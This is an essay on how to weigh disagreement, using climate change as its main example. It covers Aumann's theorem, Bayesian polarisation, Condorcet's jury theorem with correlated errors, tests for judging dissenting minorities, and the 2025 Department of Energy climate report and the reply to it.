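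Of these measures, openness to evidence seems closest to fair weighing, but the results conflict. In 2016 Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found that Americans who scored higher on "actively open-minded thinking", the willingness to seek and consider evidence against one's own view, were more divided over human-caused warming. Two years later Neil Stenhouse and colleagues found little sign of this in their survey, where open-minded people of all political views tended to be closer to the scientific consensus. In 2020 Pennycook and another group of colleagues reported that more open-minded people were more likely to accept human-caused warming, but that openness predicted beliefs better among Democrats than among Republicans.

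These scales record what people say about how they think, but someone can sincerely agree that beliefs should follow evidence and fail to notice when their own don't. People also apply the principle to some subjects and not others. *People are "consistently inconsistent" in how they reason about controversial scientific topics* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a study in which Emilio Lobato and Corinne Zimmerman asked 244 students and staff at an American university to justify their views on climate change, vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution. Only 27 people cited evidence on all four. While 80% said that new evidence would change their mind about at least one topic, nobody said so about all four, and 45% said there was at least one topic on which nothing would change their mind. It makes little sense to sort people like these into good and bad reasoners without saying what they are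 reasoning about.

A debater's certainty is poor evidence of having reasoned well. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues reported five studies of people's views on seven scientific issues and on COVID-19. The strongest opponents of the expert consensus knew the least on average and thought they knew the most. They were also more willing to bet money on their scores in a knowledge test, which suggests that they weren't just bluffing. The pattern was weaker on more politically polarised issues such as climate change, where party allegiance can lead well-informed people to reject the consensus too. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023) links strong attitudes, whether for or against science, with confidence in one's own understanding, whether or not the person's knowledge justifies it.

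People also give little weight to a speaker's expertise and conflicts of interest. In an experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), participants read a scientist's claim and learned that somebody disagreed. Their average belief in the claim was 5.94 when the dissenter was an expert on the subject and 6.24 when the dissenter was not, a small difference. Whether the dissenter had a conflict of interest did not significantly affect belief, and scientific literacy did not significantly change either result.

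### A blind test of contrarian claims

Another approach is to test the arguments instead of the people who make them, but it is hard to find competent judges who don't care which side wins. In 2016 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and three colleagues solved this problem by disguising the subject. They took claims about climate data made by contrarians, people who publicly reject mainstream climate science, such as the claim that Arctic ice is recovering. They relabelled the data as economic or population figures, reworded the claims to match, and asked economists and statisticians to judge them. The experts also judged mainstream descriptions of the data, disguised in the same way.

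The experts found the contrarian claims misleading and the mainstream descriptions accurate. They did not know the numbers were about the climate, so neither their politics nor their opinion of climate scientists can easily explain the result.

Such a claim can be true but badly misleading. For example, Arctic sea ice grew by 50% in a year, from about 3.4 million square kilometres at its smallest in September 2012 to about 5.1 million a year later. But a typical September in the 1980s had about 7 million. A statistician who saw the whole series would notice large swings around a steep decline, and would expect some rebound after the record low.

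The test covered claims about what the data show, and a person can be wrong about a trend without being wrong about its cause. It therefore provides little evidence about whether humans are responsible for the warming, and none about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce. The experts also had to take the data as given, so the test could not assess a sceptic's argument that scientists have wrongly adjusted old temperature readings. And because the experts did not know that the data described ice or temperature, they could not use physics, which might have made a short-term change more or less significant.

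Lewandowsky's team chose the claims and translated them. They aimed for representative examples, which is right for judging what the public hears, but the claims people repeat most are seldom the strongest. McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms of the hockey stick graph, for instance, were about statistical method and would make a harder blind test. Many people who repeat a misleading claim have also never seen the data, so their mistake, if they made one, was in trusting someone rather than in interpreting the data.

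### Aumann's theorem

Whether two people can both reason perfectly and still disagree is partly a mathematical question. In 1976 Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proved a theorem that seems to leave little room for it. The theorem has two main conditions:

- **A common prior.** The two people would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any evidence.
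- **Common knowledge of their probabilities.** Each knows the other's current probability for the claim, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

If both conditions hold and both people update by the rules of probability, they must assign the claim the same probability. This is true even if they have seen completely different evidence and haven't told each other what it was.

The proof is short. Call the two people Ann and Ben, and suppose Ann's probability is 70%.

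1. Ann's evidence rules out some possibilities and leaves a set of others, which we can call her cell. With different evidence she would have been in a different cell. Ben has cells too, divided up in another way.
2. If their probabilities are common knowledge, there is a larger set of possibilities, *M*, which it is common knowledge that they are in. *M* is made up of whole cells of Ann's, and also of whole cells of Ben's.
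3. Ann's probability must be 70% in every one of her cells within *M*, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given *M* is an average over those cells, so it is 70%.
4. By the same reasoning, the probability of the claim given *M* equals Ben's probability.
5. They share a prior, so there is only one probability of the claim given *M*. Ben's probability is therefore 70% as well.

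They could reach agreement by talking. If Ann says 70% and Ben says 40%, each learns that the other has different information, and each adjusts. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people who keep announcing their revised probabilities will agree after a finite number of rounds, provided there are finitely many possibilities.

So when two people go on disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have started from different priors, they may not know each other's probabilities, or one of them may not be updating correctly. The theorem doesn't show which condition failed or who is wrong. In a public controversy, several conditions usually fail at once. Hardly anyone states a probability, and many people doubt that the other side believes what it says. The theorem also assumes that everyone calculates perfectly, so it doesn't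 apply even to Christensen's two friends with their restaurant bill.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have argued that most lasting disagreements are dishonest. In their view, people who sincerely wanted the truth would give much more weight to other people's opinions, and people don't do this because they deceive themselves about how well they reason. The argument assumes that rational people share a prior, or at least that they can't treat their own as special just because it is theirs, and philosophers disagree about that assumption.

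### Whether the same evidence can support two answers

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude to a claim, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes supports more than one. Few people would mind if one juror were 71% sure of a defendant's guilt and another 72% sure on the same evidence. In the interesting cases, one person believes a claim, the other disbelieves it, and both are supposed to be rational.

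In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued against permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit opposite beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits you to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Instead of studying the evidence, you could take a pill that gives you one of those beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so the pill would seem as good as hours of careful thought. But forming a belief about someone's guilt that way is absurd. White concludes that the evidence can't have permitted both beliefs.

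Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people have different standards for weighing evidence. One person may care more about how simple an explanation is, for example, and another about how well it fits every detail. Someone who trusts her own standards expects them, but not the pill, to lead her to the truth, so she has a good reason to prefer thinking. The weak point is that this person also admits that other standards are just as rational as hers, so it isn't clear why she should expect hers to do better.

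This argument is unresolved, but it matters less than one might think. Suppose two people initially give a claim probabilities of 5% and 50%, then see evidence that both consider 1,000 times more probable if the claim is true. They end at 98% and 99.9%. Even if both starting points were rational, the difference hardly matters once the evidence is strong. Permissivism about starting points therefore cannot explain why one well-informed person is sure of a claim and another rejects it, unless they also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Uniqueness does not imply that everyone who disagrees is irrational, because people seldom have exactly the same evidence.

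Most people's disagreements about the strength of the evidence are disagreements about whom to trust, since few of them have examined the data.

### How one report can drive two people apart

Suppose a water agency announces that a town's tap water is safe. Ann and Ben live there, and before the announcement each thought that there was a 50% chance of this. They agree that the agency is one of two kinds, and they agree about how likely each kind is to make such an announcement:

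| | If the water is safe | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agency | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agency that hides problems | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A dishonest agency seldom reassures people when nothing is wrong. Ann is 90% sure that the agency is honest. For her, the probability of the announcement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 if the water is safe, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if it isn't, so her confidence that the water is safe rises from 50% to 83%. Ben is only 20% sure that the agency is honest. For him, the same probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66, so his confidence falls from 50% to 34%.

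They have heard the same words and followed the same rules, and they have moved from perfect agreement to a gap of 49 points.

The gap can spread to other sources. Suppose a second agency, which Ann and Ben both think is 50% likely to be honest, makes the same announcement. The announcement agrees with what Ann now believes, so she becomes 72% sure that the agency is honest. Ben becomes only 38% sure. They will therefore trust its next announcement to different degrees.

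Something like this may happen with climate change. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans how strongly they would believe in human-caused warming if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed on it. Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. But about a quarter of them tended to believe less as agreement rose. On average, people thought a more united field was both more skilled and more biased. This is reasonable, since scientists could agree because they had found the truth or because they shared a prejudice.

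When the figure went from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief. Imprecise answers could account for much of this, because a rise of two points should change belief by only about half a point. The result for the whole range from 50% to 99% is harder to dismiss. People's opinions of the scientists' skill also predicted their changes in belief better than their party did.

Ben made no mistake in moving from 50% to 34%. Whether he has reasoned well overall depends on why he thought the agency was probably dishonest. If it had hidden contamination twice before, he had a reason to distrust it that didn't depend on this dispute. If he distrusts it because it keeps saying the water is safe, he is using his conclusion to dismiss the evidence against it. Checking his arithmetic would not reveal the difference, because the calculation is the same in both cases.

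### Drifting apart predictably

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further, arguing that people can polarise rationally even when they could have predicted which way they would move. Standard probability theory rules this out, because if you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you more confident on average, you should already be more confident.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a coin where you can't see it and shows you a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET. If the coin landed heads, a word fits the gaps (here, "planet"), and if it landed tails, no word does. Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. Finding it makes you certain of heads. If you find nothing, the chance of heads is one third by the standard calculation. You find a word on a quarter of tosses, so your average confidence in heads is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, which is ½.

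Dorst thinks that finding nothing is ambiguous evidence. Letters that conceal a word may look promising, which should make you more confident that there is a word, but you can't be sure how promising they look. If the right confidence is two thirds when you missed a word and one third when there was nothing to find, your average confidence is now ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓, or about 58%. Someone whose puzzles have solutions when the coin lands tails will drift in the opposite direction. Dorst ran an experiment of this kind, and the two groups did diverge.

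He thinks arguments work in a similar way. People look harder for mistakes in studies they disagree with. When they find one, they know it, but when they don't, they can't tell whether the study is sound or they missed something. Over the years this pushes them towards the view they started with, even though they could reasonably expect each search to make their beliefs more accurate.

The main objection is that people who can foresee the drift should correct for it. If you know that your method leaves you at 58% on average when the coin is fair, you could lower your estimates. Dorst answers that you can't tell which of your failures deserved more confidence, so a uniform correction would also make some good judgments worse. That may be right about word puzzles, but it is less persuasive about someone who has argued about the climate for twenty years, because that person could instead have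 checked the studies they liked as carefully as the ones they disliked.

Dorst has shown at most that polarisation can be rational, not that most real polarisation is. The participants in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment all saw the same kind of simple table, with one right answer, and still leaned towards their own side. Looking for mistakes mainly in unwelcome studies may sometimes be a rational use of limited time, but a person who does it is not holding both sides' evidence to the same standards.

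### Denial as a test of irrationality

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed on LessWrong that denying human-caused warming is a better test of irrationality than believing in God. People on the site often used belief in God as their example of irrationality. Armstrong pointed out that a mild believer may expect all the same things to happen as an atheist does and respond to evidence in the same way. He argued that someone who denies human-caused warming usually has to be overconfident about a subject they don't know, demand more of evidence they dislike than of evidence they like, and put politics first.

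He did not think that accepting human-caused warming showed that someone had reasoned well. It was the default opinion at the English university where he worked, so his own acceptance was no credit to him. Acceptance would be better evidence of good reasoning in someone whose neighbours all rejected the idea.

Suppose that at the university, 1% of careful thinkers and 3% of careless ones deny human-caused warming. Denial there is three times as common among careless thinkers as among careful ones. Now suppose that in a town where most people deny it, 60% of careful thinkers and 80% of careless ones do. Denial there is only about 1.3 times as common among careless thinkers, so it is very weak evidence of how well a person thinks.

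One reader replied that he didn't know enough climatology to judge the question himself. He would be relying on other people whether or not he accepted human-caused warming, so the test would mostly measure how likely he thought climatologists were to lie or misread their data. He is largely right about laypeople. Ben's calculation about the water has the same structure, and a person with his opinion of the agency would fail a test whose only question was whether the water is safe.

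But distrust is a belief too, and people can hold it for good or bad reasons. Anyone can check climatologists' record. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 past projections of global temperature with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers accounted for actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. A doubter who has examined such evidence and found something wrong with it has better reason for distrust than one who never looked, but we can't distinguish them by their answers to a yes-or-no question about warming.

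Other readers complained that Armstrong had run several questions together, including how much warming to expect and what to do about it. Armstrong conceded that doubts about policy are not a strong sign of irrationality. But he had met people who said in a single conversation that the planet isn't warming, that it is warming naturally, and that people are warming it but stopping would cost too much. A lawyer may properly argue this way, offering a second defence in case the first fails. But someone who asserts each statement in turn as a belief, and opposes action every time, probably chose the conclusion first. One can notice this without knowing any climatology, and it applies equally to someone who keeps changing their reasons for *supporting* the same policy.

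## Counting opinions and judging dissenting minorities

People who can't check the evidence themselves have to rely on others, and the obvious way to do that is to see which side has more people. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is a good idea.

### Condorcet's jury

Suppose 11 judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least six judges are. The chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or 22.1%, where 462 is the number of ways to choose six judges from 11. The chances for seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven are 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. These six chances add up to about 75%, so the majority is more reliable than any single judge. With 101 such judges, the majority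 would be right about 98% of the time.

The result reverses if the judges are worse than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. On a question with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball problem, the majority answer of a large group can be wrong more often than one person's answer.

The size of the majority matters too. Each extra vote on one side multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a vote of six to five is worth no more than the opinion of one judge. Starting from even odds, a vote of 97 to 3 would give odds of 1.5⁹⁴, or about 36,000 trillion to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the votes of a hundred people who are slightly better than chance shouldn't make anyone that sure, because real people's mistakes are not independent.

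### When a thousand opinions count for ten

If a thousand students learn from a textbook with a mistake in it, most of them will make the same mistake, and asking more of them won't help. Statisticians can calculate how much such shared errors matter. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity and are equally accurate. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the variance of one person's error (a measure of its typical size) is *v*, the variance of the error in the group's average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* people with independent errors, it would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

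*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

So *m* is the effective number of opinions in the group.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between people's errors is only 0.1, a thousand people count for about ten independent people. A million would also count for about ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. But if the thousand people come from two groups of 500, with no correlation between one group's errors and the other's, each group counts for about ten and together they count for about 20. Once a group is large, adding a second source of evidence therefore helps far more than adding members.

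The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes, and nobody knows the value of *r* for climate scientists or for their critics. It also concerns correlated errors, not correlated opinions. A hundred people with accurate thermometers will report nearly the same temperature without copying one another, so agreement alone doesn't show that people share a source of error.

### Leaders and followers

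In a 2001 discussion of how novices can find evidence about experts, Alvin Goldman considered the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. The followers are just as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1, and even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The philosopher David Coady replied in 2006 that the followers had to choose whom to follow. If they have some ability to recognise an expert, then the number who chose the same person is evidence that he knows what he is talking about. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on someone else rarely stop thinking altogether. They notice if their source contradicts himself or keeps getting things wrong, and they can stop listening to him. Someone who would repeat anything is a poor guide even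 if no one else's opinion is counted.

Suppose a follower agrees with 95% of the leader's true claims and 80% of his false ones. The follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Agreement from ten such followers would multiply the odds by 5.6 if each judged the claim independently. One follower's disagreement would divide the odds by four, so an objection from a usually loyal supporter is much stronger evidence than another endorsement.

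Goldman is right about followers who never object, though most followers aren't like that, as his critics point out. But Coady's reply depends on how people choose their authorities. Many Americans seem to have chosen their authorities on climate change by party, which is no evidence that those authorities are reliable, whichever party it is.

### Sugar, oil and shared errors

Climate scientists could make the same errors because they read the same journals, some of their models share code, and governments fund most of the research. Near-unanimity among them is therefore much weaker evidence than Condorcet's formula would imply. Sceptics often blame the funding, saying that a scientist who dissented would lose it.

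Money has distorted science before. In *What do sugar and climate change have in common?*, Levy describes how the sugar industry paid Harvard scientists in the 1960s for a literature review that blamed heart disease on fat and found fault with studies that implicated sugar. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the review without mentioning who had paid for it, since the journal did not require authors to say. In Levy's account, the industry helped create a scientific consensus, and researchers then dismissed its challengers as cranks.

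That probably gives the industry too much credit. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer pointed out in 2018 that the Harvard scientists already held these views, and that industry funding was ordinary in nutrition research at the time. Most specialists still think that saturated fat contributes to heart disease, so the consensus was not simply wrong. But a layperson who counted experts in 1975 would have been misled about how well they had examined sugar.

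Sugar companies influenced the science, and the public heard that science from scientists. Levy thinks the climate case is different because fossil-fuel companies largely failed to influence the science, so they used their money to influence what the public believed about it. Grant reviewers may be attached to a theory, but unlike an oil company, they don't profit from the answer. Scientists who only wanted money could earn more by arguing the contrarian side.

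This is a good reply to the claim that scientists are motivated by money, but they also want their colleagues' respect, and Levy concedes that a consensus can make dissent harder to hear. We can better test whether a shared interest explains the agreement by looking at people who don't share it. Exxon's scientists worked for a company that stood to lose from action on climate change, and in internal papers most of them accepted that humans were warming the planet. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the temperature records, set up Berkeley Earth to recalculate them. Some of the money came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose fortune comes partly from oil. Muller found about the same warming as other researchers had, and in 2012 he announced that humans were almost entirely responsible.

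The physical evidence also comes from sources that don't share the same weaknesses. A city growing up around a weather station can bias its thermometer but not a satellite's measurements. The upper atmosphere has cooled, as the theory of greenhouse warming predicts, whereas extra heat from the sun would have warmed both the upper and lower atmosphere. The National Academies found that no known natural influence, including the sun and volcanoes, can explain the observed changes.

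Opinions on the other side need the same discount. More than 31,000 people have signed an American petition against the idea of dangerous human-caused warming, which its organisers mailed with a single review article. If reading that article gave the signatories' errors a correlation of 0.5, all 31,000 opinions would count for only as much as two independent ones. Levy adds that few of the signatories have any expertise in climate science.

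### How to judge a dissenting minority

Minorities are sometimes right, so one can't dismiss them for being outnumbered. A layperson who can't follow the technical argument can still check three things from Goldman's list: the dissenters' expertise, which should be in the disputed subject and not just a nearby one, their track record and their interests. Two more questions are worth asking:

- **Answers to objections.** Do they reply to the best criticism, and do they concede anything?
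- **Independent lines of evidence.** Would their case survive if one data set or argument turned out to be wrong?

Dissents that have since been settled are useful for trying out all five tests. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, argued in the early 1980s that bacteria cause most stomach and duodenal ulcers, which doctors then blamed on acid and stress. Both theories were right. Peter Duesberg, an eminent virologist at Berkeley, wrongly argued from 1987 that HIV is harmless and that AIDS has other causes, such as recreational drugs.

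| | Wegener, 1920s | Marshall and Warren, mid-1980s | Duesberg, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Meteorology, not geology | A pathologist and a junior doctor | Among the best in the world |
| Track record | Good, in another field | Short | Excellent |
| Interests | None obvious | None obvious | None obvious |
| Answers to objections | Could not say what moved the continents | Ran new experiments | Could not explain AIDS in people infected by transfusions |
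| Lines of evidence | Fossils, rocks, coastlines, traces of ancient ice | Biopsies, cultures, a deliberate infection | Mostly gaps in other people's work |

Duesberg had the best credentials of the group, so anyone who relied on credentials would have sided with the wrong man. The last two rows are much better guides. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials then showed that ulcers usually did not return if doctors eliminated the infection, and by 1994 an official American panel was recommending antibiotics. Duesberg's case weakened over a similar period, especially after 1996, when new combinations of antiviral drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS.

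Wegener's result is mixed, which seems right for the time. He had impressive evidence that the continents had moved, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them, and his estimate of the speed was roughly a hundred times too high. A fair-minded geologist in 1925 could have thought the idea promising but unproven. Most geologists accepted it in the 1960s, after measurements of the sea floor provided evidence that Wegener never had.

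People who defend a minority view often mention Wegener, who was right about continental drift, but seldom Duesberg, who wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS. Famous dissenters are a misleading sample because they are famous for having been right. Suppose there have been 1,000 dissenting minorities in science and 20 of them were right. If popular histories describe all 20 but only ten of those that were wrong, readers will think that two in three are vindicated, when the true figure is 2%.

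The questions improve on that figure without making a minority likely to be right. Suppose 70% of the 20 minorities that are right do well on them, and so do 10% of the 980 that are wrong. That makes 14 right and 98 wrong, so a minority that does well has a 12.5% chance of being right. This is about six times the earlier figure and a good reason for somebody to investigate, but relying on the minority is still a bad bet. Acting on a minority view that is wrong can do great harm. South Africa's government took Duesberg's ideas seriously and delayed giving people drugs for HIV, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

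### Five authors and the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy's July 2025 climate report is a current and harder case. Its five authors were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who study climate at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Judith Curry, formerly a climate scientist at Georgia Tech; the physicist Steven Koonin; and the economist Ross McKitrick.

Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But in *Impacts of Carbon Dioxide Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a draft from two weeks before publication, they argued that climate models are a poor guide to how much it will warm. In the models, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes 1.8 to 5.7 °C of warming. They preferred estimates based on observations, which they put at 1.8 to 2.7 °C. They also argued that researchers had used emissions scenarios that were too high, that most kinds of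 extreme weather show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. Curry (2025) said she took part because she saw a chance to "set the record straight", and that she hoped to move climate science away from alarmism and advocacy.

The draft's preface says that the authors had less than two months and concentrated on topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. Those topics are legitimate to write about, but a list of what others may have neglected is not a balanced summary. Yet Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote in the foreword that the report "faithfully represents the state of climate science today".

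More than 85 scientists wrote a reply of over 400 pages within the month allowed for comments. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarised their case, accusing the five of picking convenient data and misrepresenting other people's research. If the correlation between errors is 0.1 on each side, the 85 count for about nine independent opinions and the five for about 3.6, which reduces the majority's lead from 17:1 to about 2.5:1.

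Even that makes too much of the numbers, because neither group is a representative sample of climate scientists. Wright said that he chose the authors for their rigour and honesty, and that they don't always agree. But their broad position was already known. The blogger known as and Then There's Physics wrote in *The new DOE climate report* that he could have guessed many of the names ten years earlier, because there are so few contrarians to choose from. A minister could find five qualified doubters whether 1% or 40% of the field had doubts, and their report would look much the same. The 85 also chose themselves, by volunteering to criticise it. Surveys and counts of papers are a far better guide to how opinion divides. Curry (2025) has a reply to those too, since she accuses professional societies of "consensus enforcement", so we should also check how the five do on the questions for dissenters.

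**Their expertise** is real but covers only part of the report. Three of the five have spent their careers on the climate, but the report also deals with crops, deaths from heat, sea level and economic growth. A major assessment would normally have hundreds of authors so that specialists could write each part. Dessler and Kopp attribute some elementary mistakes to the team's small size. They also note that the report presents the effect of sinking land on local sea levels as a major conclusion, although scientists have understood it since the nineteenth century. Nearly 11% of the report's citations are to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the equivalent volume from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers impressed by the number of references should know this, although citing yourself isn't an error.

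Christy and Spencer have a mixed track record. They pioneered the measurement of air temperature by satellite. In the 1990s their temperature record showed little or no warming, and sceptics emphasised this. Other scientists then found errors, including one caused by the satellites gradually losing height. Christy and Spencer made corrections, and their record now shows warming of roughly 0.15 °C per decade.

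**Interests** don't settle much here. Koonin was once chief scientist at the oil company BP, and Wright ran a company that provides fracking services. AFP's *US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report* (2025) says that Christy and Curry have had links with the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against the scientific consensus. But many of the critics work in a field whose federal funding the same administration was cutting, so they had reason to be angry. *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025) reports that House Republicans called the National Academies' competing study partisan.

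### Three objections to the report

The specific arguments are more informative, and a layperson can follow several of them.

The draft says that American tide gauges taken together show "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise. Dessler and Kopp reply that it contains no statistical test of this, and that such tests find an acceleration both at many individual gauges and in the combined record for the contiguous United States. Worldwide, the rate has more than doubled, from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024. The critics are right on this point, because they rely on statistical tests and the draft relies on how a graph looks.

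The report compares climate models with temperatures in the US Corn Belt to argue that the models exaggerate warming. The models do predict too much warming there, but anyone who searches enough regions will find one where they did badly. The Corn Belt covers less than 1% of the planet, and farming has changed its land in ways that affect the local climate. Across the Northern Hemisphere, the models are as likely to predict too little warming as too much, according to Dessler and Kopp.

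The five did better on emissions scenarios, because many studies of the effects of warming had concentrated on the top of the range. Dessler and Kopp said, correctly, that scenarios deliberately cover a wide range and that actual emissions are near the middle of it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that UN scientists have since called a worst-case scenario implausible, and that the administration wants to rewrite part of the 2023 national climate assessment as a result. The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had made a similar complaint to the five's in *Nature* in 2020. Discarding the worst case still leaves a lot of warming, since the middle scenario implies 2.1 to 3.5 °C by late this century, compared with the late nineteenth century.

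Scientists whose work the report used also complained. Some told AFP that the report had misused their research to play down the human role in warming, and one said that it "completely misrepresents my work". Carbon Brief consulted dozens of climate scientists, including authors the report cites, and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in it. The total depends on what counts as misleading, but scientists are usually good authorities on what their own papers found.

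In *Science is Not Team Sport*, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who often criticises how climate scientists handle politics, faults both sides. He calls the report the work of a red team and the reply the work of a blue team, and thinks that together they show how not to assess science. He has a point about the method, since neither team had much reason to look for its own mistakes. But even if both teams are equally partisan, the blue team has the better argument on sea level and the Corn Belt.

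### What happened in 2026

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued over how the department set up the panel, and Wright dissolved it in September 2025. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the panel was "not exempt" from that law. SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* reports that the panel had met in secret at least 18 times. The ruling is a reason to be suspicious of how the department chose the authors, but the judge did not decide whether they were right about sea level.

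In February the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Its proposal had relied on the report, but the final version used only legal arguments. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* cites a footnote in which the agency declined to rely on the panel or its work "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". Opponents could read this as the government abandoning the report. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, says that the agency neither accepted nor rejected the report, because it had decided that it had no authority to rule on climate science. Both readings are compatible with the footnote, and an agency may also drop an argument because it would be awkward in court. The withdrawal is now in court. In mid-August *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), on the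 sceptical blog Watts Up With That?, complained that the judges had not yet set a timetable for written arguments.

McKitrick also says the court's conditions prevent the five from replying to comments as a group or publishing a revised report. If so, not publishing a joint reply shouldn't count against them. He says they have been working through the criticisms individually and will release a full set of responses if they can.

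They may be close to doing so. In *The Fix Is Still In*, Dessler (2026) wrote on 12 November that one of the authors had told him a revised report exists. Dessler calls the original "fossil-fuel propaganda" and is not a neutral judge, but his proposal to handle the revision as a scientific journal would is reasonable. Journals require authors to answer each criticism in writing, and an independent editor decides whether the answers are good enough. Without an editor, authors can ignore criticisms they find inconvenient. Even if the five publish their replies without one, readers could check what they say about the tide gauges and whether they have now done the statistics.

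## How far disagreement should lower confidence

When well-informed people do disagree about a claim, as they do about the origin of COVID-19, someone who already has an opinion must decide how much to lower their confidence. Philosophers mostly start with disagreements between two people, where it is easier to see what matters, and then ask how much of what they find also applies to disputes between large groups.

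### The restaurant bill

In Christensen's restaurant case, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic get $43 and $45 for the same share of a bill. He thinks each friend, even the one who did the sum correctly, should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely.

For example, suppose you and your friend each get sums like this right 95% of the time, and your mistakes are independent. On 4.75% of evenings only you are right, on another 4.75% only she is, and on at most 0.25% you are both wrong and give different answers. So when you disagree, you are right about 49% of the time. You could reasonably be 95% sure of your answer before learning that she disagrees, but only about 49% sure afterwards.

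You can't get back to 95% confidence by trusting your own sum, because whether that sum is right is the question in dispute. Under a rule that Christensen calls Independence, you can rate the other person's reliability only on grounds that don't depend on your own reasoning about the disputed question. This leads to his version of conciliationism, on which you should lose confidence to the extent that you have strong independent reasons to think your opponents are as well informed, and as likely to have reasoned correctly, as the people who agree with you.

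Someone who ignored the rule could also give herself a flattering track record. If she decided after each of 20 disagreements that her friend had made the mistake, she would count herself right all 20 times. She could then conclude that she was much better at arithmetic than her friend without ever checking an answer with a calculator. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, credits this objection to the philosopher Adam Elga.

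### When both friends have checked

In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen describes a case that seems to call for the opposite response. This time you do the sum on paper, check it, do it another way and then use a reliable calculator several times. You get $43 every time. Your friend has also been writing down numbers and pressing buttons, and she says she has consistently got $45. Many people feel you should lose hardly any confidence, even though she seems to have been as careful as you were.

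Jennifer Lackey explains such cases by what people know about themselves. In her example, a colleague of six years says over coffee that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. You know that you aren't joking, drunk or hallucinating, but you can't be as sure about him. Since you had excellent reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, you may conclude that something is wrong with him. Lackey thinks Independence is therefore false, because your confidence in the sum is part of your reason for judging him less reliable.

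Christensen replies that you can reach the same conclusion without breaking the rule, because you can calculate it without relying on what the bill came to. Two people who have honestly checked a sum that many times will almost never get different answers. If they announce different answers, one of them is probably joking, lying or badly impaired. Suppose the chance of this is one in 1,000 for your friend but one in 100,000 for you, because you know your own intentions and how much you have drunk. The odds are then 100 to 1 that the problem is hers, so you can stay about 99% sure of your answer.

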